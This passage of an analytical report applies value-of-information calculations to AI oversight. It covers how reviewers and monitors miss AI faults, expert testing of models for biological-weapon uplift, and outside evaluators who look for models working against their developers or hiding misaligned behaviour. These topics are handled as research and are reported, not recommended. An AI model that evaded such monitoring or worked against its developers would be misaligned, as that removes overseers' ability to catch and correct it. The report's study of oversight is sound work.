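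A company may also do better with fewer, slower reviews. Suppose an expert can read 20 summaries carefully and catch 80% of faults, or read 40 quickly and catch 40%. With a 15% fault rate, the expert catches 2.4 faults on average either way. A company that counts completed reviews would choose the quick reading, even though it wrongly discards 3.4 sound summaries instead of 1.7, which lowers the total value from $790 to $620.

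A good ranking can help keep reviewers alert. If ten of 1,000 outputs are faulty and the ranking puts six of them in the top 50, 12% of the outputs the expert reviews are faulty instead of 1%. In the bonus example, the payment needed for careful work falls from $250 to about $21. The Wharton summary also argues that oversight is cheaper when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. However, the other four faulty outputs are among the 950 that nobody reads, so the company still needs to check some of those at random.

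An important case should remain eligible for a second review in case the first one fails. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the American food-assistance programme. Cases flagged by the AI went to a reviewer and were then excluded from ordinary review, while unflagged cases could still receive it. As a result, combining AI with ordinary review was more vulnerable to reviewers failing to correct flagged errors than to the AI missing errors.

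To make any of these adjustments, a laboratory has to know what share of errors its experts miss, which it can estimate by planting errors. If an expert catches 12 of 40 planted errors, the detection rate is about 30%, and engineers can use that figure in the ranking instead of an optimistic guess. The estimate applies only to errors like those planted. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people have corrected, which are more realistic than invented ones, but this leaves out mistakes that nobody has caught.

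## Expert testing of biological and other severe risks

A laboratory has to test before release whether its model would help with a biological attack, because it cannot wait for an attack to find out.

### From a threshold to a test

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe how to design such a test. They work at Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI models, and draw mainly on cybersecurity. They recommend four steps:

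1. Name the decision that the test will inform.
2. Describe who might cause harm, and how.
3. Choose the abilities that would make a critical difference to those people.
4. Set the level at which each ability becomes dangerous.

In one example, a decision-maker worries that software developers at a power plant or similar site could use a model to attack it. These developers already know the site and how to program, so the decision-maker would learn little from testing the model on either. A better test is whether the model could help them move through the site's network undetected. Starting with the decision also helps avoid gathering information that nobody will act on.

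Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI model Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. A laboratory can test for CB-1 by watching people with little training attempt a task. It needs leading experts to test for CB-2, because few others can tell whether a model's idea is both new and workable.

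Laboratories combine these expert tests with cheaper ones. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic used adversarial testing by experts, uplift trials (which measure how much a model improves people's work), and automated tests for both thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework distinguishes automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", such as expert adversarial testing.

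A laboratory can run automated tests on every version of a model and call in experts when the scores approach a threshold. Suppose an automated screen costs $2,000, an expert study costs $100,000, and one version in five needs the study. Screening first costs an average of $22,000 per version, compared with $100,000 if experts study every version. Screening works only if scores still distinguish between models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks by 2025. Once most new models reach the threshold, the laboratory has to rely on its experts again.

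### What laboratories disclose about expert time

Laboratories publish some of the inputs for a VOI calculation, but too few to complete one. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview tests, lists at least 12 experts for the adversarial testing in biology. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, two exercises each had 16 participants and a 16-hour limit, according to the system card as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). If everyone used the full time, the two exercises took 512 person-hours, not counting the graders' work.

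The published details differ for other risks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research. METR had access to the model for 10 business days, used five tasks and received no payment. For cyberattacks, the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives results from internal tests but not the number of hours experts worked.

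No laboratory appears to have published its expert hours or costs for every risk domain, or a value-of-information calculation for dividing them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether biology gets more expert time than cyberattacks because its findings are more likely to change the safeguards, or because the laboratory knows more biologists.

### A trial with 153 novices

The trial by Hong and colleagues is described in enough detail to assess the value of its information. Models had done well on written biology tests, but those results did not show whether the models could help beginners do the physical work. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or involved no more than about ten people.

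The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

Their five tasks represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used unrelated, low-risk materials. Participants got goals without instructions and had to work out which supplies they needed. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before random assignment, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

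The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Some percentages in the table are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
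| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the central tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells (79.7% against 62.5%), but this single result is weak evidence because the analysis compared several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons.

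The AI group did make faster progress. It successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and supplies wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

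### Which decision the trial could change

The most obvious decision is whether to keep strict biological safeguards on a model, and Anthropic had made it before the trial began. According to *System card*, a summary of its weapons tests, Anthropic could not rule out in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 would give serious help with weapons, so it released the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Evidence of a large benefit from AI would have confirmed this choice, so only evidence of little or no benefit could have reversed it.

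Such a reversal would have had some value, because safeguards also block legitimate research. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Evidence of a large benefit would have mattered more to a developer that lacked strict safeguards or was about to publish a model's weights, because it could have persuaded the developer to add safeguards or keep the weights private.

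The trial was too imprecise for either purpose. When planning it, the team assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

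The combined estimate is more informative. A lognormal curve fitted to its interval gives about a 13% chance that AI more than doubles the success rate on a typical task. Suppose a laboratory needs strict safeguards only if AI has an effect that large. It should then relax them only if wrongly relaxing them would do less than about seven times as much harm as wrongly keeping them. The possible harm from relaxing them includes a pandemic, so most laboratories would probably put the ratio far higher than seven.

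At a ratio of 1,000 to one, the chance of a doubling would have to fall below 0.1%. With about 6% of people completing the central tasks, a trial would need roughly 620 people in each group to show this, even if the two groups did equally well. A trial with 153 people therefore had almost no chance of justifying weaker safeguards. It was more likely to prompt stronger ones, because a very large benefit would have shown up even in a trial this small.

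Hong and colleagues do not give the trial's total cost. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, so they spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory in total. At an illustrative $30 an hour, their pay alone would be about $680,000. A laboratory could get more precision for the same money by counting the steps people complete instead of finished workflows, because many more people make partial progress. But it would then need evidence that partial progress predicts the ability to cause harm.

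### How long the result stayed relevant

OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the trial ended, and participants in the AI group got access to both. The paper came out in February 2026, 34 weeks after the first session. By the earlier formula for the lifetime of evidence, if a model entered service when the trial began and stayed for a year, the published results would be available for only 35% of that time. If it stayed for six months, they would appear after it had left service. The AI companies may have learned the results sooner, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders.

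Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Newer models make fewer errors with DNA sequences, and beginners are getting better at using these models. The finding that only 6.6% of people succeeded without AI should stay useful for longer, because it does not depend on a particular model. It could help the designers of the next trial choose easier tasks, a longer study or a larger group. This finding may have been the trial's most useful information, although it would not have changed any laboratory's safeguards by itself.

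### Anthropic's judgements on its 2026 models

In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This does not contradict the trial, because the trial's models were by then more than a year old and its participants were complete beginners who never had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Another CB-1 test would have had little value for this release unless it could have led Anthropic to remove those safeguards. Whether the model had reached CB-2 was the more important question.

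In June, Anthropic described the CB-2 judgement on Claude Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models, and in September it still attached some uncertainty to the judgement on Mythos 5.1. Expert tests are worth more when a model is close to a threshold, so this uncertainty was a good reason to spend more time on them. But the two judgements are hard to compare, because Anthropic had updated its threshold for new weapons by August (*Risk Report*, 2026).

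In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one exercise, and 14 of 16 in the other, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new or which technical details mattered. The participants also had trouble with the software and tools around the model, so the exercises may have understated what it can do.

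Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The safeguards therefore limited what most users could do, regardless of what the CB-2 tests found.

### Whether expert tests would catch a sudden change

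Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but doubts that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. Each model does somewhat better than the last, and he expects that someone will eventually find a way around the remaining weaknesses. He also wants Anthropic to explain what score would have convinced it that the model had crossed the threshold.

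A small test can easily miss the rare expert team that can get around a model's weaknesses. If one team in 20 could do it, a test with 16 independent teams would have a 44% chance of including no such team. The laboratory would need 59 teams to have a 95% chance of including at least one. It could probably do better by giving a few teams more time, better tools and the methods that worked best in earlier tests, because it needs to find the best achievable result rather than the average one.

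Past scores are also an unreliable guide to the next model. In a trial where people used models to write virology protocols, the average number of critical errors was 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2*. Anyone extending the trend from the first two scores would have predicted more errors with Mythos Preview. No participant produced a complete protocol, so the improvement was not a sudden leap to dangerous ability.

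Mowshowitz objects more strongly to Anthropic's judgement on AI research. He thinks Mythos 5.2 should have triggered the company's threshold for AI speeding up that research, and cites a METR estimate that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling caused by AI. If a doubling is the dividing line, METR's estimate is close enough to it that more evidence could easily change the decision. In biology, the best report scored 3 out of 10. If crossing either threshold were equally serious, an extra expert hour would probably have been more valuable for assessing AI research than for another biology exercise of the same kind.

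### Fixed thresholds and explicit valuation

Gekker and colleagues argue that a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, closely tied to a threat and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. People should settle disagreements about the threshold when they design the test, because by the time the results arrive the laboratory has a finished model, perhaps a launch date, and a reason to prefer a lower estimate of the harm.

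An explicit valuation of harm is easier to adjust to get a desired result than a fixed limit is. In the earlier release example, the better test flagged some models, each with a 47% chance of a serious flaw, and the laboratory restricted them. If someone lowered the assumed loss for releasing a flawed model from $200,000 to $80,000, full release of those models would become the better choice under the same calculation. A fixed limit also lets engineers prepare safeguards in advance and lets an auditor compare a score with the limit without reconstructing the laboratory's view of what harm costs.

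These advantages depend on the threshold being clear and stable. CB-2 describes an ability in words, and the public cannot tell which test score would meet it. Anthropic's 2026 updates to its thresholds may have been sensible responses to new evidence, but a laboratory is not firmly bound by a limit it can revise as its models approach it. Gekker and colleagues also base their advice on experience and acknowledge that nobody has yet validated it experimentally.

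A threshold also does not determine how many expert hours to spend finding out whether a model has crossed it, or make explicit how the laboratory weighs a missed danger against an unnecessary safeguard. A laboratory that adds safeguards whenever the chance of a dangerous ability exceeds 5% is implicitly treating a missed danger as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard. If its biology team uses 5% and its cyberattack team uses 20%, the implied ratios are 19 and 4. There may be good reasons for the difference, but the laboratory can examine them only if it calculates these ratios.

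A laboratory can use both methods by setting its thresholds, and its response to crossing them, in advance, then using VOI to decide which tests get expert time. An estimate that understated harm could then lead the laboratory to assign experts to the wrong test, but could not by itself justify releasing a model that had crossed a threshold. Each severe risk would still need a minimum amount of testing, because a team that wanted to avoid crossing a threshold could otherwise assign few experts to look for the dangerous ability.

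### What outside assessors study

Outside assessors can check some of these judgements, but the laboratory usually decides which ones. METR's work on Opus 5.5 covered AI research and did not test whether the model complied with Anthropic's thresholds. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will work more closely with its staff: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that these first assessments focus on alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use, rather than on dangerous help with biology.

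Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, or about 3,800 hours if all work full time. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether adversarial tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR has also provisionally agreed to assess the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

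Apollo can publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

More outside testing would need people who are hard to find. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He also warned that auditors who work alongside a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them.

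OpenAI's agreements let METR set its own priorities within the training run and change its searches as it learns more, so METR could move hours from a test that looks settled to one that might still reveal a serious failure. But OpenAI chose alignment as the subject, so METR cannot move those hours to biology, even if it concludes they would be worth more there.

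## Deciding which AI pilots to fund

Companies that use AI models also have to choose what to test, and a pilot can cost more than its results are worth. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies EVPI and EVSI to this choice. Srivastava invented all the use cases and set the risk thresholds, so the figures illustrate the calculation rather than any real company's results.

The framework judges a use case at a particular scope, which covers what the AI may do, who checks it and how many cases it handles. For example, a refund system could recommend refunds to an employee, issue them once an employee approves, or issue them by itself up to a limit. The company makes three decisions about each version:

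1. Screen the scope: decide what the system may do in a pilot, and under which limits.
2. Fund the experiment: decide whether the pilot is worth its cost.
3. Authorise expansion: decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether there is enough evidence of a benefit at the larger scope.

### Which pilots pay for themselves

The company funds a pilot if the pilot's expected value of sample information (EVSI) exceeds its cost, or if the company states an independent reason for running it. A pilot that costs more than its expected value of perfect information (EVPI) fails the value test without an EVSI calculation, because EVSI can't exceed EVPI.

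| Use case | Cost of live pilot | EVPI | EVSI | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend refunds | $80,000 | $157,211 | $151,051 | Fund |
| Issue refunds after approval | $140,000 | $341,766 | $335,104 | Redesign first |
| Issue refunds alone | $200,000 | $88,629 | $86,105 | Trial run without action only |
| Knowledge assistant | $70,000 | $227,354 | $226,455 | Fund |
| Account reconciliation | $60,000 | $111,678 | $110,154 | Fund |

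The pilot with the highest calculated EVSI, $335,104, gets no funding. The company wants to expand that system to 1,644 refunds a day, but its risk rules would forbid the expansion whatever the pilot found. Because the pilot cannot change the decision, its true EVSI for that expansion is zero. The software produces a large figure only because it leaves out the risk rules, so Srivastava disregards it.

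A pilot can also be valuable by stopping a bad project from going ahead. In the invented results, the knowledge assistant performs well and employees use it, but it loses about $162,000 a year, so the company redesigns it.

In every row, the EVSI is at least 96% of the EVPI. A smaller pilot might therefore be almost as informative and cost less, but Srivastava estimates the value of only one pilot design for each use case.

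The funding rule also leaves out the option of waiting for better models. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper by a venture investor, compares deploying now, running a pilot and waiting. In Tewari's model, a company learns how to use AI by running a pilot, which beats waiting only if that skill is worth more than the pilot costs. Faster progress in AI can make full deployment less attractive than piloting or waiting if the installed system would gain little from later improvements.

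### Trial runs that nobody acts on

Srivastava recommends a $15,000 shadow run for the system that issues refunds on its own. During the run, the AI decides what it would do with each real request, but nobody carries out its decisions. The company can count the AI's mistakes but not see how much staff time the system would save, because staff still do all the work. The run's EVSI about value is therefore zero.

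Hospitals face the same limit. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) explain that a silent run can measure accuracy, differences between groups of patients and the likely number of alerts, but not whether patients do better once staff act on the AI's output.

Information about errors can still justify the expense. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that British radiologists ran an AI system on chest X-rays without seeing its output, and that the hospital used the findings to configure the system and prepare its safety case. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found, in an experiment with upgrades to AI components, that shadow runs caught 40% of the faults detected before activation, all of which isolated tests had missed. But somebody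 has to check who was right when the AI and the staff disagree. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which human error explained nearly half of the disagreements.

The shadow run's EVSI is zero only because Srivastava separates value from risk. If the company subtracted the cost of wrong refunds from net benefit, the EVSI would be positive whenever the run's results could change a decision. Srivastava does not estimate that EVSI, so nobody knows whether the run is worth $15,000.

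As a rough estimate, if a good result would let a company run a live pilot with an expected net benefit of $50,000, the shadow run pays for itself when the chance of a good result is above 30%. But a good result would be no use if the only follow-up were the $200,000 pilot in the table, which costs more than twice its EVPI. The company therefore needs a cheaper follow-up in mind before it starts the shadow run.

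### How many cases a review team can cover

In another example, 1% of a refund system's actions are unsafe, and each one that gets through costs $200. The company tolerates an expected loss of $300,000 a year. Its reviewers check 600 randomly chosen cases a day, or every case if there are fewer than 600, and catch 85% of the unsafe actions they see.

| | Pilot | Proposed expansion |
|---|---|---|
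| Cases a day | 300 | 1,644 |
| Expected annual loss without review | $219,000 | $1,200,120 |
| Share of unsafe actions that reviewers must catch | 0% | 75% |
| Share they would catch | 85% | 31% |
| Expected annual loss with review | $32,850 | $827,820 |

At 300 cases a day, the company would stay within its tolerance without any reviewers, so it can't tell from a successful pilot whether the team can cope with the expansion. At 1,644 cases a day, reviewers see only 36.5% of the refunds and catch 85% of the unsafe ones among them, or 31% of all unsafe refunds.

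The most cases the company can handle follows from two quantities. An unreviewed case has an expected cost of $2 (1% of $200), and the company tolerates about $822 a day, so it can leave 411 cases unreviewed. Checking 600 cases with 85% accuracy removes as much expected loss as checking 510 perfectly. The ceiling is therefore 510 + 411, or about 921 cases a day. In general,

V = ρB + A/(365ql)

where V is the ceiling, B is the number of reviews a day, ρ is the share of unsafe actions that reviewers catch, A is the annual tolerance, q is the share of actions that are unsafe and l is the loss from each. The formula applies when there are at least as many cases as reviews.

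To handle 1,644 cases a day, the company would need 1,451 reviews a day. Hiring more reviewers helps only up to a point, because they catch 85% of errors. Even if they checked every case, the company would exceed its tolerance above about 2,740 cases a day.

The 85% is an assumption. *READY or Not* (2026), another framework for deploying AI agents, asks companies to label such figures as assumptions until they have tested their reviewers. If the true figure is 70%, the ceiling falls to 831. Rushing the reviewers could easily lower their figure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that patent examiners given less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that these patents are less likely to be valid. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows in a model that sending more decisions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe.

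If the company instead required approval for every refund, the queue would grow by 1,044 cases a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When the load exceeds that maximum, the company slows the system, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers.

### Evidence from a supervised system

Under Srivastava's rules, evidence from a closely supervised system never counts towards giving it more autonomy. When a person approves every refund, they can catch the AI's mistakes before they cause any loss, so a good record may be due to the reviewer. Evidence can carry over to a higher volume, but only up to six times the volume tested, and only if the company states and evaluates its reasons for expecting similar results.

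Utah is taking a different approach with an AI system that renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The first doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. In the second phase, the company will check only 10% of cases. Srivastava's rule would not allow that step based on the first phase alone.

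The rule is stricter than a value-of-information calculation would be. The Utah doctors' verdicts reveal some of the AI's mistakes, so a Bayesian analyst would discount this evidence instead of ignoring it. But analysts could disagree about how much to discount it, because the doctors work for Doctronic, the company that makes the system, and people who see a recommendation may be inclined to accept it. A flat ban avoids that disagreement but wastes some evidence. A shadow run in which doctors decide without seeing the AI's answer would avoid part of the problem, but it could not show what happens when patients act on the AI's decisions.

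Companies also have to prove that their controls work at the proposed scale. Srivastava accepts only tests in which somebody plants unsafe actions among live cases, and uses the lower end of the confidence interval as the control's catch rate. A control can show a catch rate of at least 90% by catching all of 29 planted actions, or at least 95% by catching all of 59. Without planting, it would take about 5,900 cases to get 59 unsafe actions.

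The plan for 1,451 reviews a day is weak by this standard because it works only if reviewers catch almost exactly 85%. Reviewers could prove that rate by catching 19 planted actions in a row, but those who really catch 85% would manage this only about 5% of the time. If they checked all 1,644 cases, a catch rate of 75% would be enough, and a test with roughly 100 planted actions would probably confirm it.

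Test results also go out of date. Srivastava's companion framework, *R-BED* (2026), ties each result to the exact model, prompts, tools and controls that the company tested. A result may still hold after a small change to a prompt, but a new model may invalidate it. If a result needs a retest, the company can rely on it for a limited time to keep the system's existing permission, but not to give the system more authority.

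### Risk limits outside the value calculation

Srivastava compares six ways to control the refund system's errors. The most valuable one uses automated checks to send suspicious refunds to a reviewer, and has a net value of about $2.01 million a year. But its expected loss of $333,033 is 11% above the tolerance, so it doesn't meet the framework's requirements. Using the same checks at 1,400 cases a day would reduce the expected loss to $283,605 and the net value to $1.71 million.

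With automated checks, the company could handle at most about 1,480 cases a day without exceeding its loss limit. Cutting the volume to that level would avoid $33,000 in losses but reduce net value by about $200,000, even though net value already subtracts those losses. A company that accepts this treats each dollar of loss above its limit as if it cost at least seven dollars.

A fixed limit can be justified because, like a capability threshold, it is harder to manipulate than a forecast, and because customers may suffer harm that never appears in the company's accounts. *R-BED* does not let business benefits offset a prohibited harm, and it does not convert harms such as a loss of dignity into money.

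However, EVPI and EVSI, which are normally never negative, can become negative when a company has a separate binding limit, because the limit may force it to act on what it learns. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (R. A. Blau, 1974) describes an example in which a limit on the probability of a bad outcome made both measures negative.

One of Srivastava's examples has this problem. Expansion would earn $1.5 million before losses from unsafe actions, which could reach $1.2 million if the controls caught nothing. The company may expand only if it expects the controls to catch at least 75% of unsafe actions. Its prior mean is 70%, as if it had seen 14 catches and 6 misses, so it cannot expand yet. Testing the controls with 59 planted actions has an EVSI of $364,648.

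Srivastava gives the EVPI as $1,139,964, but this is the average gain from expanding regardless of the true catch rate. If the limit still applies once the company knows the true rate, the EVPI is about $421,000. If the prior had averaged 80% (16 catches and 4 misses), the company could have expanded at once under the limit. Learning the true rate could then only block an expansion that is profitable under the model, so the EVPI would be about −$295,000 and the company would not test under the funding rule.

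The rule about live evidence prevents the company from benefiting by not testing its controls. If the company adopts the expected-loss check, a control gets no credit until a test shows that it works, so skipping the test also means giving up the expansion.

Separate tests can also leave out the cost of oversight. If employees approve every refund and the company handles only 600 a day, the software recommends expansion once the controls pass a live test. But its value test excludes the cost of the reviews, and the fuller accounts elsewhere in the paper show that this plan loses $21,900 a year. Srivastava points out the conflict and says the company must reconcile the two estimates before acting.

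The software passes 279 automated tests, which confirm that it follows the rules but not that the rules lead to better choices. *R-BED* lists seven untested hypotheses about the wider method. One is that assigning monitoring by the severity of possible harm avoids more harm than dividing it equally or directing it at the most frequent failures.

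## A calculation for three risk domains and 600 expert hours

Srivastava's framework evaluates each pilot separately, but a laboratory with a fixed number of expert hours also has to compare tests with one another. The example below divides 600 hours among three risk domains: biology, cyberattack and fraud. All its numbers are hypothetical.

In each domain, the laboratory must choose between light and strong safeguards for a new model. Strong safeguards prevent more harm, but they block legitimate users and cost more to run.

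### The inputs

For each domain, the laboratory starts with a normal prior for the net advantage of light safeguards during the model's time in service. The mean m is its best estimate, in millions of dollars, and a negative mean favours strong safeguards. The standard deviation s measures how uncertain the estimate is. The third input, n₀, is the number of expert hours that would provide as much information as the prior contains.

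| Domain | m | s | n₀ | Choice without tests | Chance that this choice is wrong | EVPI ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −80 | 40 | 400 | Strong | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Cyberattack | 5 | 20 | 200 | Light | 40.1% | 5.73 |
| Fraud | 0 | 4 | 50 | Either | 50% | 1.60 |

The EVPI is s × L(|m|/s), where L is the unit normal loss from the shoulder-surgery calculation. For cyberattack, |m|/s is 0.25 and L(0.25) is 0.2863, so the EVPI is 20 × 0.2863, or $5.73 million. Removing all uncertainty in all three domains would be worth $7.66 million, about three-quarters of it from cyberattack.

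Biology has the highest stakes and the widest uncertainty, but by far the lowest EVPI. The light safeguards could be $2 million to $158 million worse than the strong ones, and the laboratory would choose strong safeguards at either end of that range.

### From hours to dollars

Suppose experts spend n hours on a domain and their results alone suggest an advantage of x. The laboratory combines x with its prior:

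revised estimate = m + [n/(n + n₀)] × (x − m)

If n equals n₀, the revised estimate is halfway between the prior and the test result. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (Heath, Kunst and colleagues, 2019) calls n₀ the prior effective sample size. One of the four methods it compares uses the same fraction to approximate the EVSI of complicated medical models.

Before the tests, the laboratory does not know x, so it cannot know where its revised estimate will end up. It can work out the spread of possible revised estimates, which has a mean of m and a standard deviation of

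s′ = s × √(n/(n + n₀))

The tests change the decision only if the revised estimate crosses zero. The expected gain is therefore

EVSI = s′ × L(|m|/s′)

For 490 hours on cyberattack, s′ is 20 × √(490/690), or 16.85. The ratio |m|/s′ is 0.297, L is 0.268, and the EVSI is $4.52 million. As the hours increase, s′ approaches s and the EVSI approaches the EVPI.

### Dividing the 600 hours

The next table applies the formula to several splits, with hours in the order biology, cyberattack and fraud. Values are in millions of dollars.

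| Rule | Hours | Biology | Cyberattack | Fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 200/200/200 | 0.00 | 3.49 | 1.43 | 4.92 |
| By stakes | 400/100/100 | 0.02 | 2.53 | 1.30 | 3.85 |
| Neyman rule, equal weights | 432/153/15 | 0.02 | 3.13 | 0.77 | 3.92 |
| More hours for fraud | 0/400/200 | 0 | 4.32 | 1.43 | 5.75 |
| Highest total EVSI | 0/490/110 | 0 | 4.52 | 1.32 | 5.84 |
| Fewer hours for fraud | 0/550/50 | 0 | 4.62 | 1.13 | 5.75 |

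The best split is worth 19% more than the equal split and 52% more than the split by stakes. The Neyman rule also does badly, as it did with the 5% failure limit, because it gives most of the hours to biology, where results are noisiest.

To find the best split, the laboratory compares the value of one more hour in each domain, which is

φ(|m|/s′) × s′ × n₀ / [2n(n + n₀)]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. At 490 hours on cyberattack and 110 on fraud, another hour in either domain adds about $1,900, so moving hours between them gains nothing. If the laboratory can hire suitable experts for less than $1,900 an hour, it should also ask for a bigger budget.

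The total value changes little near the optimum, as was often the case for splits between stages of training. Giving cyberattack anywhere from 400 to 550 hours and fraud the rest loses less than 2% of the total value. Giving fraud no hours loses about 20%, because the first few dozen hours spent on fraud are very productive.

### Why biology gets no hours

Biology gets no hours because the laboratory already has a clear choice, and a realistic number of hours has almost no chance of reversing it. After 60 hours, the revised estimate has a standard deviation of $14.4 million. The estimate would have to rise by $80 million, or 5.5 standard deviations, to favour light safeguards.

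| Hours on biology | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4 cents |
| 100 | $14 |
| 200 | $1,600 |
| 400 | $20,000 |
| 600 | $48,000 |

In cyberattack, where the prior is close to the point of indifference, 60 hours are worth $1.84 million.

Returns in the biology column increase at first instead of diminishing. Doubling the hours from 100 to 200 multiplies their value by more than 100, because a larger study can move the estimate further. A small sample in a nearly settled domain is therefore worth very little. Here even all 600 hours would be worth only $48,000, so the laboratory loses nothing by leaving biology out. With a less extreme prior, however, a large study can be valuable even when a small one is worth very little.

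### If the estimate for biology is wrong

If the mean for biology were −20 instead of −80, the laboratory would still choose strong safeguards if it ran no tests, but the chance that this choice is wrong would rise from 2.3% to 31%. A 300/230/70 split of the expert hours would then be worth $8.25 million, compared with $5.84 million if biology received no hours.

| Hours | Total if biology's mean is −80 | Total if it is −20 |
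|---|---|---|
| 0/490/110 | 5.84 | 5.84 |
| 60/440/100 | 5.72 | 6.27 |
| 200/200/200 | 4.92 | 7.39 |
| 300/230/70 | 4.90 | 8.25 |

The laboratory loses $2.41 million if it uses −80 when it should have used −20, and $0.94 million if it makes the opposite mistake. The equal split is never best, but it loses less than $1 million in both cases, which is an advantage when nobody trusts the inputs.

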